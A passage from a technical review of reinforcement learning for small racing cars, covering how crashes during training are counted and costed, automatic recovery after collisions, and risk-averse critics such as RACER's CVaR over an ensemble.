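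| No slow lap | 4.0 | 14.6 | 206 |

The new definition changes the ranking. The version trained on general photographs was the first to complete a lap, but the full system was the first to complete a clean one. Ranking the five versions by time to the first clean lap also gives the same order as ranking them by total collisions, while ranking them by time to the first lap does not. This match is partly expected, because a car that keeps colliding cannot complete a clean lap. The newer measure is still the better guide to safety here, although each version had only one run on the real course.

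The conference version probably has the times to the first clean lap swapped for two simulated courses, Sim-F and Sim-G. It gives 8.11 minutes for Sim-F, but in the preprint the car needed more than 15 minutes to complete any lap there. It gives 41.54 minutes for Sim-G, where the first lap took under three minutes.

### Counting over the whole of training

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argues that researchers should count everything unsafe that happens during training, as well as test the finished policy. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the paper's simulated tasks, compares the aim to a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

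In these tasks, each step has a cost *c* as well as a reward. The cost is normally 1 if the robot does something unsafe, such as touching a fragile object, and 0 otherwise. Ray and his co-authors recommend the cost rate, the average cost over all *T* steps of training:

$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$$

Some researchers prefer to report failures during training as a rate rather than a total, so that runs of different lengths can be compared. They count all costs, including those within the designer's limit, because equal costs usually mean equal risk.

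Their own results support counting during training. They tested a method that raises the penalty for unsafe behaviour until the policy keeps to a set limit. Averaged over 18 tasks, its final policies exceeded the limit by 2.6 per cent as much as an ordinary learner's did, but its cost rate over the whole of training was 24.5 per cent of the ordinary learner's. Some of the cost during training was within the limit, but measuring only the excess at the end misses almost all of that cost. The method also earned only 24 per cent as much reward as the ordinary learner.

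Ray and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over a long run can hide early failures. Suppose a car crashes 50 times in its first 10,000 steps and never again. Its crash rate is 5 per thousand steps after 10,000 steps, but falls to 0.5 per thousand if training continues to 100,000 steps, even though the car has suffered the same damage. Reporting the total number of crashes alongside the rate avoids this problem.

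Reporting when the failures happened also helps. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the point in training by which 90 per cent of the violations had occurred. If a car's speed limit rises during training, an early point is reassuring because it means most of the failures happened at low speed.

Another weakness of the cost rate for cars is that it counts unsafe steps rather than separate events. At ten steps a second, a car that leans against a wall for three seconds adds 30 to the total cost, while a rollover that ends the run adds 1.

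Some newer work still puts final performance first. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a faster set of simulated tasks, calls a policy safe if its cost after training stays below a threshold. It reports violations during training in an appendix.

### What a failure costs

A count treats failures as equal, but a collision and a rollover can have very different consequences. If a run has several kinds of failure, its total cost is

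$$C = \sum_k N_k\, c_k$$

where *N* is the number of failures of each kind *k* and *c* is the cost of one. This cost has at least four parts.

A crash can leave the car needing repair. Stachowicz and colleagues capped the FastRLAP car's speed to avoid damage, but acknowledge that fast collisions during training could still damage it.

A failure can also take up a person's time. If backing away from a wall takes five seconds and setting a rolled car upright takes someone five minutes, one rollover takes as much time as 60 collisions. Someone also has to stay nearby throughout training in case the car rolls over.

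The learning lost to failures is harder to measure. A stuck FastRLAP car barely moves for three seconds, or 30 steps, before it begins its recovery move. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that failures also use up some of the critic's capacity, because the network has to fit rare and extreme outcomes. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026), however, treats crashes in simulation as useful because they let the car fully explore the limits of its driving.

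None of the measures in the table captures danger to bystanders. Indoor-A ran through a building with glass walls and open corridors, where narrowly missing someone would not have counted as a failure. The risk depends on how often the car crashes, who is near the course, and what separates them from the car.

### What recent papers on physical cars report

Some recent papers that test physical cars count the crashes that happen during training in simulation. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning* reports 15,747 collisions in 20 million simulated steps, or one every 1,270 steps. The policy then drove a real car without further training, and the paper acknowledges that training on this scale would be infeasible on a real car.

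*Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) also plots the cumulative number of crashes during simulated training. When the car crashes in an evaluation, the researchers move it back to the centre of the track and add five seconds to its lap time, as in RoboRacer competitions. A lap with a crash can therefore have the same recorded time as a slower lap without one.

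For training on the real car, *ReBound* (2026) reports how much help the car needed, which was only placing it on the course and changing its batteries. This is good evidence that the car could recover by itself, at least on the courses tested, with one training run on each, but it is little evidence of how often the car crashed. The courses were closed loops lined with flexible hoses, which the car could hit but not cross.

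Counts of human interventions also depend on the person watching. Someone who stops the car early will record more interventions and fewer crashes than someone who waits. This matters for the monitored training in *Continual-RL*, which needs some human intervention at the start.

Hildisch and colleagues trained on the real car and list reducing boundary violations during training as future work, but their tables include only violations that happened after training. Their plots of lap times during training leave out every lap with a violation, so the early part of a curve can make the driving look cleaner than it was.

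## Recovering from a crash without a person

Most reinforcement learning methods assume that the learner returns to a starting point after every attempt. A simulator does this instantly, but on a real track a person has to walk over and move the car. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) argues that these waits are the bottleneck in many physical tasks, because the robot collects no data until someone arrives.

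If the car keeps recording while it waits, 20 minutes against a wall would add 12,000 nearly identical steps to its replay buffer. Stachowicz and colleagues warn that learning can fail when the car's experience becomes less varied in this way.

### Learning without resets

Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much an ordinary method, SAC, depends on resets by training simulated robots with gaps of 1,000 to 200,000 steps between resets. Performance fell sharply as the gap grew. For a running robot, they solved the problem by leaving future rewards out of the critic's target at every thousandth step, so that each estimate no longer depended on an endless series of later ones. The same change did not solve the problem for a simulated fish that had to swim to a target, because the fish had little reason to swim away after arriving, which it had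 to do before it could practise again.

A closed race track is more like the running task. Each lap brings the car back to the start, so it can keep practising and needs a reset only after a failure.

Eysenbach and colleagues propose training two policies, one for the task and a reset policy that earns reward for returning the robot to states like the starting one. The reset policy's critic checks every action before the robot takes it. If the critic's value $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ falls below a threshold, the robot drops the action and the reset policy takes over. When a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, this value estimates the probability that the robot can get back. The robot calls a person only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

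In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 per cent without lengthening the training. The method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training in a pushing task, and about a tenth as many with a running robot near a cliff. Eysenbach and colleagues ran all these tests in simulation, and they acknowledge that the reset policy may still miss a dangerous state early in training. With a fast car, there is the added difficulty that by the time the critic detects the danger, the car may be going too fast for any command to save it.

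Learned resets have also done badly on harder tasks. When Sharma and colleagues had a simulated arm insert a peg, a learner with frequent resets succeeded every time, while the methods designed to work without them almost never did. On an easier task, however, practising without resets made the policies more robust to unfamiliar starting positions. From those positions, the scores of two such policies fell by 2 and 14 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the policy trained with resets. A car that resumes from odd angles after each crash may benefit in the same way.

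### How FastRLAP practises

Stachowicz and colleagues wrote a short recovery script for FastRLAP rather than having it learn to reset itself. They put most of their effort into making the car learn quickly between crashes.

Training on a new course starts with a person driving one slow lap, which took between 17 seconds and 2 minutes 40 seconds. The system picks a few points along it as checkpoints, three or four on each indoor course. The next checkpoint may be 40 metres away and out of sight, so the car has to find its own way there. A state machine, a small program with fixed rules, then runs the practice:

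1. It gives the policy the direction and distance to the next checkpoint and lets the policy drive.
2. When the car gets close to the checkpoint, the program selects the following one, and after the last it returns to the first.
3. If the car collides or gets stuck, the program takes over, picks a random steering angle and reverses a short distance.
4. It then hands control back to the policy.

The reversing move is a pseudo-reset that leaves the car near where it failed, but in a slightly different position from which it can try again. The policy could not reverse the car itself, because the slowest speed it can request is 0.5 m/s forwards. Without the script, a car facing a wall would keep pushing against it.

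The reward combines speed-made-good with the two penalties:

$$r = v_{\text{good}} - 10\,S - 0.2\,K\,|a|$$

Here $v_{\text{good}}$ is speed-made-good and *a* is the sideways acceleration. *S* equals 1 when the car is stuck, *K* equals 1 when it collides, and each is 0 otherwise. Getting stuck therefore reduces the reward by 10, and a collision with a jolt of 20 m/s² reduces it by 4, which is only as much as the car receives for one step at 4 m/s. The car usually loses far more reward from lost driving time. For example, a car that could have driven at 3 m/s loses about 78 in discounted reward during the three seconds before the program declares it stuck.

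Learning to interpret camera images from scratch would take too long, so Stachowicz and colleagues trained the first layers of the network beforehand. They used RECON, a collection of recordings in which people drove a different robot, a Clearpath Jackal, slowly around outdoor areas. They trained a critic on these recordings, using the same kind of reward, to judge how well each action would bring the Jackal to a goal. They then froze the layers that process images and discarded the rest. The recordings contain no fast driving, so these layers can help the car recognise obstacles and open ground but not teach it to race.

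During practice, half of every training batch comes from the slow lap and half from the car's new driving. On Indoor-C, the tight course, the slow lap lasted 17 seconds, so about 170 steps supply half the training data throughout the run. These steps give the critic examples of a complete lap, which the car's early driving lacks. Training many times on a small amount of data increases the risk of overestimating the value of actions, and an ensemble of ten critics reduces this risk.

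Stachowicz and colleagues also limit how much each command can differ from the previous one. If the policy drew a new random steering angle every tenth of a second, the servo would smooth out most of the variation, and the critic could hardly learn which command had caused which movement.

### Lap times and collisions

The table gives the conference version's results for the five real courses. That version counts the first lap without a collision, not just the first lap. The expert drove the same car while watching it from outside.

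| Course | Slow lap (s) | First clean lap (min) | Best lap (s) | Median of last five (s) | Expert (s) | Median collisions, last five laps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor-A | 54 | 4.1 | 32.7 | 39.0 | 25 | 0 |
| Indoor-B | 70 | 12.4 | 44.2 | 65.7 | 43 | 3 |
| Indoor-C | 17 | 7.3 | 10.9 | 11.7 | 7 | 0 |
| Outdoor-D | 43 | 11.0 | 17.1 | 22.7 | 18 | 0 |
| Outdoor-E | 160 | 19.3 | 62.1 | 94.0 | 40 | 3 |

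The car completed a clean lap within 20 minutes on every course, and its best lap was at least 36 per cent faster than the slow lap. Compared with the expert's, its best lap was about three per cent slower on Indoor-B, slightly faster on Outdoor-D, and between 31 and 56 per cent slower on the other three courses. Stachowicz and colleagues write that the lap times come within five per cent of the expert's, which is true of the best laps on only two of the five courses. The car's typical laps at the end of training were slower than its best, and on Outdoor-E they took more than twice as long as the expert's.

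Unlike the car, the expert could see around corners. On Indoor-C, Stachowicz and colleagues also had a person drive using only the view from the car. This person's best lap took 11.1 seconds and the median lap 14.4, with a median of two collisions per lap. FastRLAP's best lap took 10.9 seconds and its median over the whole run was 13.3, so on this course it did at least as well as a person with the same view.

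The car also learned behaviors that nobody had rewarded directly, such as braking late for tight corners and letting its rear slide out on a slippery floor. On Outdoor-D, it learned to keep to the paths and avoid the tall grass that slowed it down. To check that the network was using the images, the researchers gave the critic recorded images from this course with a range of steering angles. The critic gave low values to the angles that would have taken the car into an obstacle.

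The researchers did only one training run on each real course, so these results don't show how much the times would vary from one training run to another.

### Removing one part at a time

Stachowicz and colleagues tested the parts of FastRLAP by removing or replacing them on Indoor-C and Sim-G, a simulated dirt track. For Sim-G, the time to the first clean lap and the best lap time are averages over three runs, given with standard deviations. The Indoor-C figures again come from single runs.

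| Version | Indoor-C best lap (s) | Sim-G first clean lap (min) | Sim-G best lap (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.9 | 6.9 ± 0.9 | 19.3 ± 0.1 |
| No slow lap | 16.0 | 9.8 ± 2.2 | 20.5 ± 0.9 |
| No pre-training | 12.7 | 10.3 ± 2.2 | 19.3 ± 1.3 |
| Image network trained on general photographs | 19.7 | 8.2 ± 1.4 | 21.0 ± 2.7 |
| DINOv2, a larger general image network | 17.0 | 8.6 ± 1.7 | 20.6 ± 1.3 |
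| Position estimate instead of images | 12.7 | 9.5 ± 2.0 | 21.1 ± 1.7 |

The slow lap seems to matter most. Without it, the car took twice as long as the full system to complete a clean lap on Indoor-C, and its best lap was about five seconds slower. It was also slower on both simulated measures, although three runs are too few to be sure of the size of the difference.

The evidence for pre-training on another robot's driving is more mixed. In simulation, the version without pre-training reached the same best lap time but took longer to reach it, partly because training the image layers during practice leaves time for fewer updates. The two general-purpose image networks were slightly behind the full system in simulation but did badly on the real course. With the network trained on photographs, the car's best lap was slower than the person's slow lap, though the preprint describes it as slightly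 better. DINOv2 delayed each command by about 40 milliseconds, which may partly explain its poor result.

Stachowicz and colleagues also trained a policy without any practice, using only 15 minutes of good driving saved from a successful FastRLAP run. With no chance to make mistakes and correct them, the policy never completed a clean lap on Indoor-C.

The test of pseudo-resets is the weakest, although they let the car practise alone. The preprint reports one simulated run without them. The robot had 156 collisions instead of 48, its best lap took 21.7 seconds instead of 18.0, and it took more than twice as long to complete its first lap. But the simulated robot was a Jackal, which can reverse and turn on the spot, so its policy could learn to free it. The real car's policy can only drive forwards, so without pseudo-resets the car would probably have stayed at the first wall it hit head-on.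 The simulation therefore probably understates how much the real car needs them. The conference version repeats the claim that removing pseudo-resets leaves the robot stuck, but gives no figures. The researchers also did not compare random reversing with any other recovery move.

### What recovery saves and what it costs

The car collided 343 times while training on the three indoor courses (82 on Indoor-A, 135 on Indoor-B and 126 on Indoor-C). Stachowicz and colleagues report that nobody had to intervene. Resetting the car by hand, at 30 seconds per collision, would have taken almost three hours, longer than the driving itself.

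The car still hit something 343 times. A pseudo-reset begins only after the impact, so it cannot soften it. The speed cap gives the car some protection, and on Outdoor-D Stachowicz and colleagues started with a low cap and were able to raise it gradually. They state that the system does not explicitly account for safety during training and suggest making the learner more cautious about risk, which Stachowicz and Levine later did in RACER.

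Automatic recovery also takes time and wears out the robot. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) recorded both in *Practice Is Not Free*, using a small robot arm with two tasks that reset each other, putting a cube in a tray and taking it out. Under their simplest scheduling rule, the arm spent 27 per cent of its working time on failed attempts. Having the arm call a person after two failures in a row saved no robot time. In their logs, an attempt straight after a failure was about as likely to succeed as any other. A car wedged under a table would probably be more likely to fail again, since it would start the next attempt still wedged.

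Quick recovery raises a further problem, which is how bad the critic should consider a crash to be. Many learners treat a collision as the end of the run and count no reward after it, as in the rollover example earlier. If the car is driving again two seconds later, this greatly exaggerates the loss. *ReBound* treats the crash and the recovery as one long step. If they take *L* steps together, the critic's target becomes

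$$y = r + \gamma^{L}\, Q(s_{\text{after}}, a')$$

where $s_{\text{after}}$ is the state once the car can drive again. In the simulated course used to analyse the method, recovery took 38 steps on average, or just under two seconds. With γ at 0.99, the delay costs about a third of the value that follows. The full method also subtracts the average reward from every step, because the estimates otherwise become large and unstable.

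In simulation, ReBound's final policies crashed less often than policies trained to treat each collision as the end of an episode, even though a crash reduced ReBound's expected reward less. On three courses, ReBound collided in 3, 30 and 33 per cent of test runs, compared with 70, 87 and 73 per cent for the other policies. It also spent less of its training time recovering. The researchers think this is because the value no longer drops so steeply just before a crash, so the critic can learn it more accurately. However, a version that treated recovery as instantaneous drove recklessly and crashed in every test run.

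ReBound's advantage may depend on the learning algorithm. These results came from an algorithm that plans a few steps ahead. When the researchers combined ReBound with SAC, the algorithm most learning cars use, test scores rose on two courses and fell on the third. On the real car, with one training run per method, ReBound averaged 2.0 m/s and the conventional version averaged 1.4 m/s.

ReBound's recovery controller is more elaborate than FastRLAP's. It uses lidar readings to plan one second ahead, drives at no more than 1 m/s, and returns control after 1.5 seconds without contact. But both controllers rely on the car always being able to drive away. A rollover that took someone five minutes to fix would last 6,000 steps, and γ to that power is practically zero, so the method would treat it as the end of the run. The formula also doesn't account for broken parts.

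### Upside down or buried

Reversing works only if the wheels can push against the ground. If the FastRLAP car landed on its roof, it would register as stuck and spin its wheels in the air until a person turned it over.

Some hobby trucks can already flip themselves back onto their wheels. Traxxas' *Self-Righting. More Fun. Less Hassle* lists six models that do this "in most cases" when the driver holds down a button. A patent reproduced in RPX's *Self-righting model vehicle* explains that when a motor speeds up a heavy part of the vehicle, the body turns slightly the other way. The controller measures the body's angle and how fast it is rocking, then speeds up or slows down the part in time with the rocking until the truck rolls back onto its wheels. According to a related patent on uspto.report, the heavy part can be the truck's own wheels and tyres.

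The Slash, which FastRLAP uses, is not one of the six models, and Traxxas gives no success rate. The car also pivots on its body to right itself, so a lidar or camera on the roof could get in the way or break. The trick suggests that a small car could right itself without extra limbs, but nobody seems to have built it into a car that learns by trial and error.

The same effect can help before the car lands. In *Dom, cars don't fly!*, Pokhrel, Datar and Xiao (2025) used throttle and steering to control a small vehicle's angle in mid-air, aiming to prevent landings on the roof, which would end the drive. Speeding up the wheels pitches the body. Turning the spinning front wheels also tilts it slightly sideways, though it cannot change the car's path through the air. They tested precise control mainly on a gimbal, a mount that lets the vehicle rotate freely, and added an outdoor demonstration.

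Robots with legs have more ways to recover than cars because their joints can push the body up. In *Robust Fall Recovery for Armless Bipedal-Wheeled Robots Via Force-Guided Learning* (2026), a real robot with wheels on its legs learned to stand up from its front, back or side, including on grass and gravel. *Learning to Recover* (2025) trained similar robots, but their success rate dropped sharply on uneven ground, especially stairs, where they often fell again. A car has only its wheels and steering, unless its designers add something like the unfolding solar panel that helps flip the lunar rover in *Design and Experimental Validation of the Separation and Deployment System* (2026).

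A car can get stuck in soft ground even when it is upright. In one of FastRLAP's simulated courses, mud could trap the robot permanently. Promit, Chakma and colleagues (2026), in *Escape Without a Recipe*, trained a simulated Mars rover to free itself from loose soil without showing it any particular manoeuvre. It escaped in 62.5 per cent of trials on average, with a range of 28 to 81 per cent across five training runs. The best scripted manoeuvre worked in 7 trials out of 32, and random commands worked in none. This suggests that random reversing is unreliable off-road, but the rover could drive and steer its wheels separately, which a model car cannot, and nobody has yet tested the policy on a real rover.

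Recovery moves can also appear without being scripted. The real off-road robot in *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) backed up and tried a slightly different angle when something blocked it, although its training had not encouraged this. The robot planned its commands with a learned model of its own motion. FastRLAP's policy could not have discovered this move because it cannot command reverse.

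Recovery can also begin while the car is sliding, before it hits anything. *Race to Recovery* (2026) first trained a policy in simulation to race with controlled slides, then adapted it to regain control from bad starting states. Over 294 simulated starting states, the policy recovered almost three times as often as a standard path-following controller. The paper then tested both on a real F1TENTH car, with 179 runs in total across three different starting skids, and the learned policy did better in each skid.

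## Teaching the car to weigh its worst outcomes

Stachowicz and Levine's RACER makes the learner more cautious than FastRLAP's by having the policy maximise the average of its worst outcomes, usually the worst tenth. Its critics therefore estimate how likely each possible return is, whereas an ordinary critic estimates only the average return of an action.

### What an average hides

Suppose a car can take a bend on a slow line or a fast one. The slow line always gives a return of 300. The fast line gives 310, except in 2% of attempts, when the car rolls over and the return is 0. The fast line's average return is 0.98 × 310, or 303.8, so a policy trained to maximize average return takes it despite the rollovers.

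On the fast line, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of the 2 per cent that end in a rollover and another 8 per cent that end well, with an average of 248. The worst tenth on the slow line averages 300, so a policy trained on the worst tenth slows down.

Averages also mislead when researchers measure safety as a cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, within the paper's limit of 25, but the average over its worst ten runs is 100.

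A larger crash penalty would also change the choice of line. If a rollover gave −200 instead of 0, the fast line would average 299.8, just below the slow one. But the penalty counts only in proportion to the crash probability the critic predicts. Early in training, a critic that has not been trained on rollovers in this bend may predict a probability near zero, so even a huge penalty has little effect. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) found that raising the collision penalty did not make training safer in simulated flights with a small drone.

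### A critic that predicts a distribution

RACER's critic divides the range of possible returns into bins and outputs a probability for each bin. This output, written Z(s, a), is a distribution of returns, and the critic learns it by applying the Bellman update to the whole distribution:

$$Z_{\text{target}} = r + \gamma\, Z(s',a')$$

The update multiplies each possible return from the next state by γ and adds the reward *r*, but leaves its probability unchanged. The results rarely match the bins, so the program splits each probability between the two nearest bins. With bins 10 apart, γ at 0.99 and a reward of 3, a return of 280 becomes 280.2, so 98 per cent of its probability goes to the 280 bin and 2 per cent to the 290 bin. If the car rolls over in RACER's simulations, the run ends and all the probability goes to a return of zero.

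Training then moves the critic's prediction towards this target. The loss for critic *i* is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(r+\gamma Z_i'(s',a')\,\big\|\,Z_i(s,a)\big)\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where $Z_i'$ is a slightly older copy of the same critic. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how badly the prediction *q* fits the target *p*. The order matters. With the target first, the loss becomes very large when the car rolls over and the critic had given that outcome almost no probability. One earlier formula in the paper has the two the other way round, but the loss for the ensemble uses this order, which is the usual one for critics with bins.

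An ordinary critic has to fit a single number to returns that are usually 310 but occasionally 0. Because it minimises squared error, the rare zeros make its estimate fluctuate. Stachowicz and Levine think this is why ordinary learners also ended up slower in their tests. A critic with bins can assign 2 per cent of the probability to zero and the rest to 310.

### Computing the worst tenth

The average of the worst outcomes is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. In RACER, α = 0.9 means averaging the worst 10 per cent of outcomes, α = 0 means averaging all of them, and values closer to 1 make the policy more cautious. Many other papers use α for the fraction of outcomes averaged, so α = 0.1 in those papers means the same as α = 0.9 in RACER.

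Stachowicz and Levine define CVaR as the average of the outcomes below a cut-off, the value that marks off the worst tenth. This definition fails when many outcomes share the same value. On the fast line, the cut-off is 310 and only the rollovers lie below it, so the definition gives 0 instead of 248. The program therefore has to be able to count part of a bin. It works on the probabilities $P_i$ and returns $z_i$ of the bins, ordered from lowest to highest:

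1. Add up the probabilities from the bottom: $C_i = P_1 + \dots + P_i$.
2. Clip these sums at the chosen fraction and rescale them: $\hat C_i = \min(C_i,\,1-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$.
3. Take differences to get new probabilities: $\hat P_i = \hat C_i - \hat C_{i-1}$, with $\hat C_0 = 0$.
4. Average the returns with the new probabilities: $\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \sum_i \hat P_i z_i$.

For the fast line, the sums are 0.02 and 1. Clipping them at 0.1 and rescaling gives 0.2 and 1, so the new probabilities are 0.2 for a return of 0 and 0.8 for a return of 310. The average return under these probabilities is 248.

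In step 3, the pseudocode in the paper takes the differences of *C* instead of those of the clipped sums. This recovers the original probabilities, so the procedure would return the ordinary average, 303.8, whatever the value of α. The mistake is in both the preprint and the conference version. It is almost certainly a misprint, since the text describes the correct step and the car's behaviour in the experiments changed with α.

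The four steps use only sums, differences and a minimum, so the program can calculate how a small change in the action would change the worst tenth. The program needs this calculation to improve the policy.

### Combining several critics

A single critic can represent aleatoric uncertainty, such as a 2 per cent chance of hitting a hidden root, but it does not reliably represent epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. A critic trained only on driving at 2 m/s may still output a narrow distribution for 3 m/s, because it had no data at that speed to correct its estimate.

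RACER therefore trains an ensemble of critics independently. Where the buffer holds plenty of experience, the critics all learn to fit it and their predictions come to agree. Elsewhere nothing forces them to agree. RACER averages their probabilities bin by bin into a mixture,

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(z)$$

and computes the CVaR of that.

Suppose four critics predict a return of 10 for certain, while a fifth predicts 0 or 10 with even odds.

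| Prediction | Chance of 0 | Chance of 10 | Mean | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first four critics | 0% | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Fifth critic | 50% | 50% | 5 | 0 |
| Average of the five values | – | – | 9 | 8 |
| Mixture | 10% | 90% | 9 | 0 |

In the mixture, the fifth critic's prediction of 0 has a probability of exactly one tenth, so it makes up the entire worst tenth. It barely lowers the mean, and averaging the five CVaRs reduces the value only to 8.

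The mixture's CVaR can never be higher than the average of the critics' CVaRs. To prove this, write τ for 1 − α and use another formula for CVaR:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(p) = \sup_c f(c,p), \qquad f(c,p) = c - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[\max(0,\,c-Z)\big]$$

Here *c* is a trial cut-off and sup means the highest value that any *c* can give. Raising *c* by a small amount raises the first term by that amount and lowers the second by that amount times P(Z < c)/τ. The total therefore increases until a fraction τ of the outcomes lies below *c*, where it equals the average of the worst fraction τ.

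For a fixed *c*, *f* is linear in the probabilities, so its value for the mixture is the average of its values for the critics. Therefore

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat p) = \sup_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_i f(c,p_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sup_c f(c,p_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \text{CVaR}_\alpha(p_i)$$

All the critics must share one cut-off on the left, while each uses its own best one on the right, which can't lower the total. In the example, the best cut-off is 10 for the first four critics and 0 for the fifth. If all five use 10, the first four score 10 each and the fifth scores −40, so the average is 0.

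The paper's appendix states the same inequality, but its proof does not work. The proof starts from the formula for the average of the *highest* outcomes, which is an infimum (a lowest value) of linear functions and so gives the opposite inequality for mixtures. It also treats a mixture as a weighted sum of returns, but an equal mixture of 0 and 10 gives 0 half the time and 10 the other half, while the weighted sum is always 5. The inequality is still correct for the worst outcomes, as the argument above shows.

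The average of the CVaRs and the CVaR of the mixture can also be equal. Both would be 9 if the fifth critic's chance of 0 were only 5 per cent. In this example, using the mixture adds caution only when that chance is above 10 per cent.

Stachowicz and Levine also prove that the gap between the two sides cannot exceed the average earth mover's distance between each critic's worst tenth and the mixture's. This distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other, multiplied by how far it would move. In the table's example, the gap and the limit are both 8. The limit does not guarantee that disagreement makes the policy more cautious. In a counterexample they give, two critics disagree about the worst half of outcomes and the gap is still zero. In tests on randomly generated distributions, the gap was usually close to the limit, but these distributions did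 not come from critics trained on driving.

Shortly before one simulated drive ended in a rollover, only one critic predicted the failure. The mixture's mean stayed high, but its CVaR fell sharply. Stachowicz and Levine chose this drive as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a lone critic is right.

*Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) describes a later system for full-size cars at junctions without traffic lights. Its policy instead maximises the average of the critics' CVaRs, which is 8 in the example. The system measures disagreement separately, as the standard deviation of the CVaRs, which is 4. Averaging reduces the influence of any single critic, whether it is mistaken or right. Stachowicz and Levine did not test a version of RACER that uses the average, so it is unclear how much of RACER's safety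 comes from using the mixture.

### Making untried actions look uncertain

The critics may happen to agree about an action that the car has never tried. RACER therefore adds a term to each critic's loss that makes the predictions for such actions more spread out:

$$\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_i + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,\mathcal{H}\big(Z_i(s,a)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\bar\pi}\,\mathcal{H}\big(Z_i(s,a)\big)$$

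Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the predicted returns, which is highest when every bin has the same probability. (The entropy in SAC's bonus measures the randomness of the actions.) RACER caps the speed the policy can command and raises the cap during training. The policy is $\bar\pi$ without the cap and π with it. Minimising the loss makes the critics' predictions narrower for permitted actions and wider for actions beyond the cap.

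Suppose the bins run from 0 to 300 and the critics all predict 280 for a speed just above the cap. If the entropy term spread that prediction evenly across the bins, the mean would fall to 150 and the mean of the worst tenth to 15. Conservative Q-learning, which inspired this term, lowers the predicted return of untried actions directly.

The term has drawbacks. The value of a flat prediction depends on where the designers put the lowest bin, not on how dangerous the action is. Narrowing the predictions for permitted actions could also hide a rare risk, although the first part of the loss counteracts this where the buffer contains failures. When the policy outputs a speed well below the cap, the two sets of actions are almost the same, so the two entropy terms nearly cancel.

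### Training the policy

The policy's loss is the negative of the mixture's CVaR, averaged over states from the buffer:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat Z(s,a))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the replay buffer and $\hat Z$ is the mixture. For each batch, the program updates the critics, averages their predictions for the policy's current actions, and computes the worst tenth. It then adjusts the policy to make its actions score slightly better. Only the policy runs while the car drives, so these calculations don't delay the commands.

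Stachowicz and Levine give the policy only the current state and consider the return from there onwards, so it does not exactly maximise the worst tenth of whole runs. To do that, the policy would have to take into account the reward already collected, because the best choice in a bend could depend on how the earlier laps had gone. They use CVaR to train the policy, but the critics' targets contain ordinary returns. If the targets used CVaR too, the pessimism would build up with each step. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) found that methods which build up pessimism in this way did worse than one that applies a risk measure to the whole return.

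The same paper warns against adding CVaR to SAC without other changes. SAC's critic counts the bonus for random actions as part of the return, so the "worst tenth" would partly reflect how random the policy is, not just how badly the car might drive. RACER's published losses leave this bonus out.

A crash also affects CVaR only through the return it loses. In RACER's simulations, a rollover ends the run, so the car loses all the return it would have collected afterward. A car that can back away from a wall in two seconds loses much less, and its worst tenth of returns might be almost as good as its average.

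### Earlier cautious learners

Kahn and colleagues had already used an ensemble to make a small car careful during training. Their networks predict collisions directly. Each takes a camera image and a planned sequence of commands and outputs a score *f*, which the logistic function L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) turns into a collision probability. To be cautious, the program adds the spread of the scores before converting them:

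$$\tilde P = L\Big(\mathbb{E}[f] + \lambda\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[f]}\Big)$$

The planner multiplies this collision probability by a cost that grows with the square of the speed, and adds a cost for missing the target speed. In unfamiliar surroundings the probability is high, so the car slows down and its first collisions happen at low speed. Once it has learned from them and the networks' predictions agree, it speeds up.

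The spread arises because each network trains on its own random sample of the data and because the program switches off random parts of the networks when they predict. The program adds the spread before converting the scores to probabilities because the logistic function is nearly flat at its ends. After the conversion, networks with very different negative scores would all give probabilities near zero and appear to agree.

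This formula reacts to disagreement in either direction. If five networks all give a score of −3, the collision probability is about 5 per cent. If the fifth instead gives −13, an even safer prediction, the spread increases and, with λ at 1, the combined estimate rises to 27 per cent. In RACER, by contrast, a critic that is much more optimistic than the others hardly affects the worst tenth.

Kahn and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car with a webcam and collision switches on its front. Each training run consisted of about 200 short drives, roughly 15 minutes in total, with a target speed of 1.2 m/s. The car had 13 per cent fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s with the uncertainty term than without it. Both versions ended up avoiding collisions in almost 70 per cent of drives. The researchers did only two runs of each version, so the difference in crashes could easily be due to chance.

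Their simulated drone gives better evidence. The researchers replaced the uncertainty estimates with a constant to check whether the estimates were informative or just made the drone slower everywhere. Small constants did not improve safety, and a large one made the drone much safer but far too slow. The version with real uncertainty estimates balanced speed and safety better. RACER's experiments have no equivalent test.

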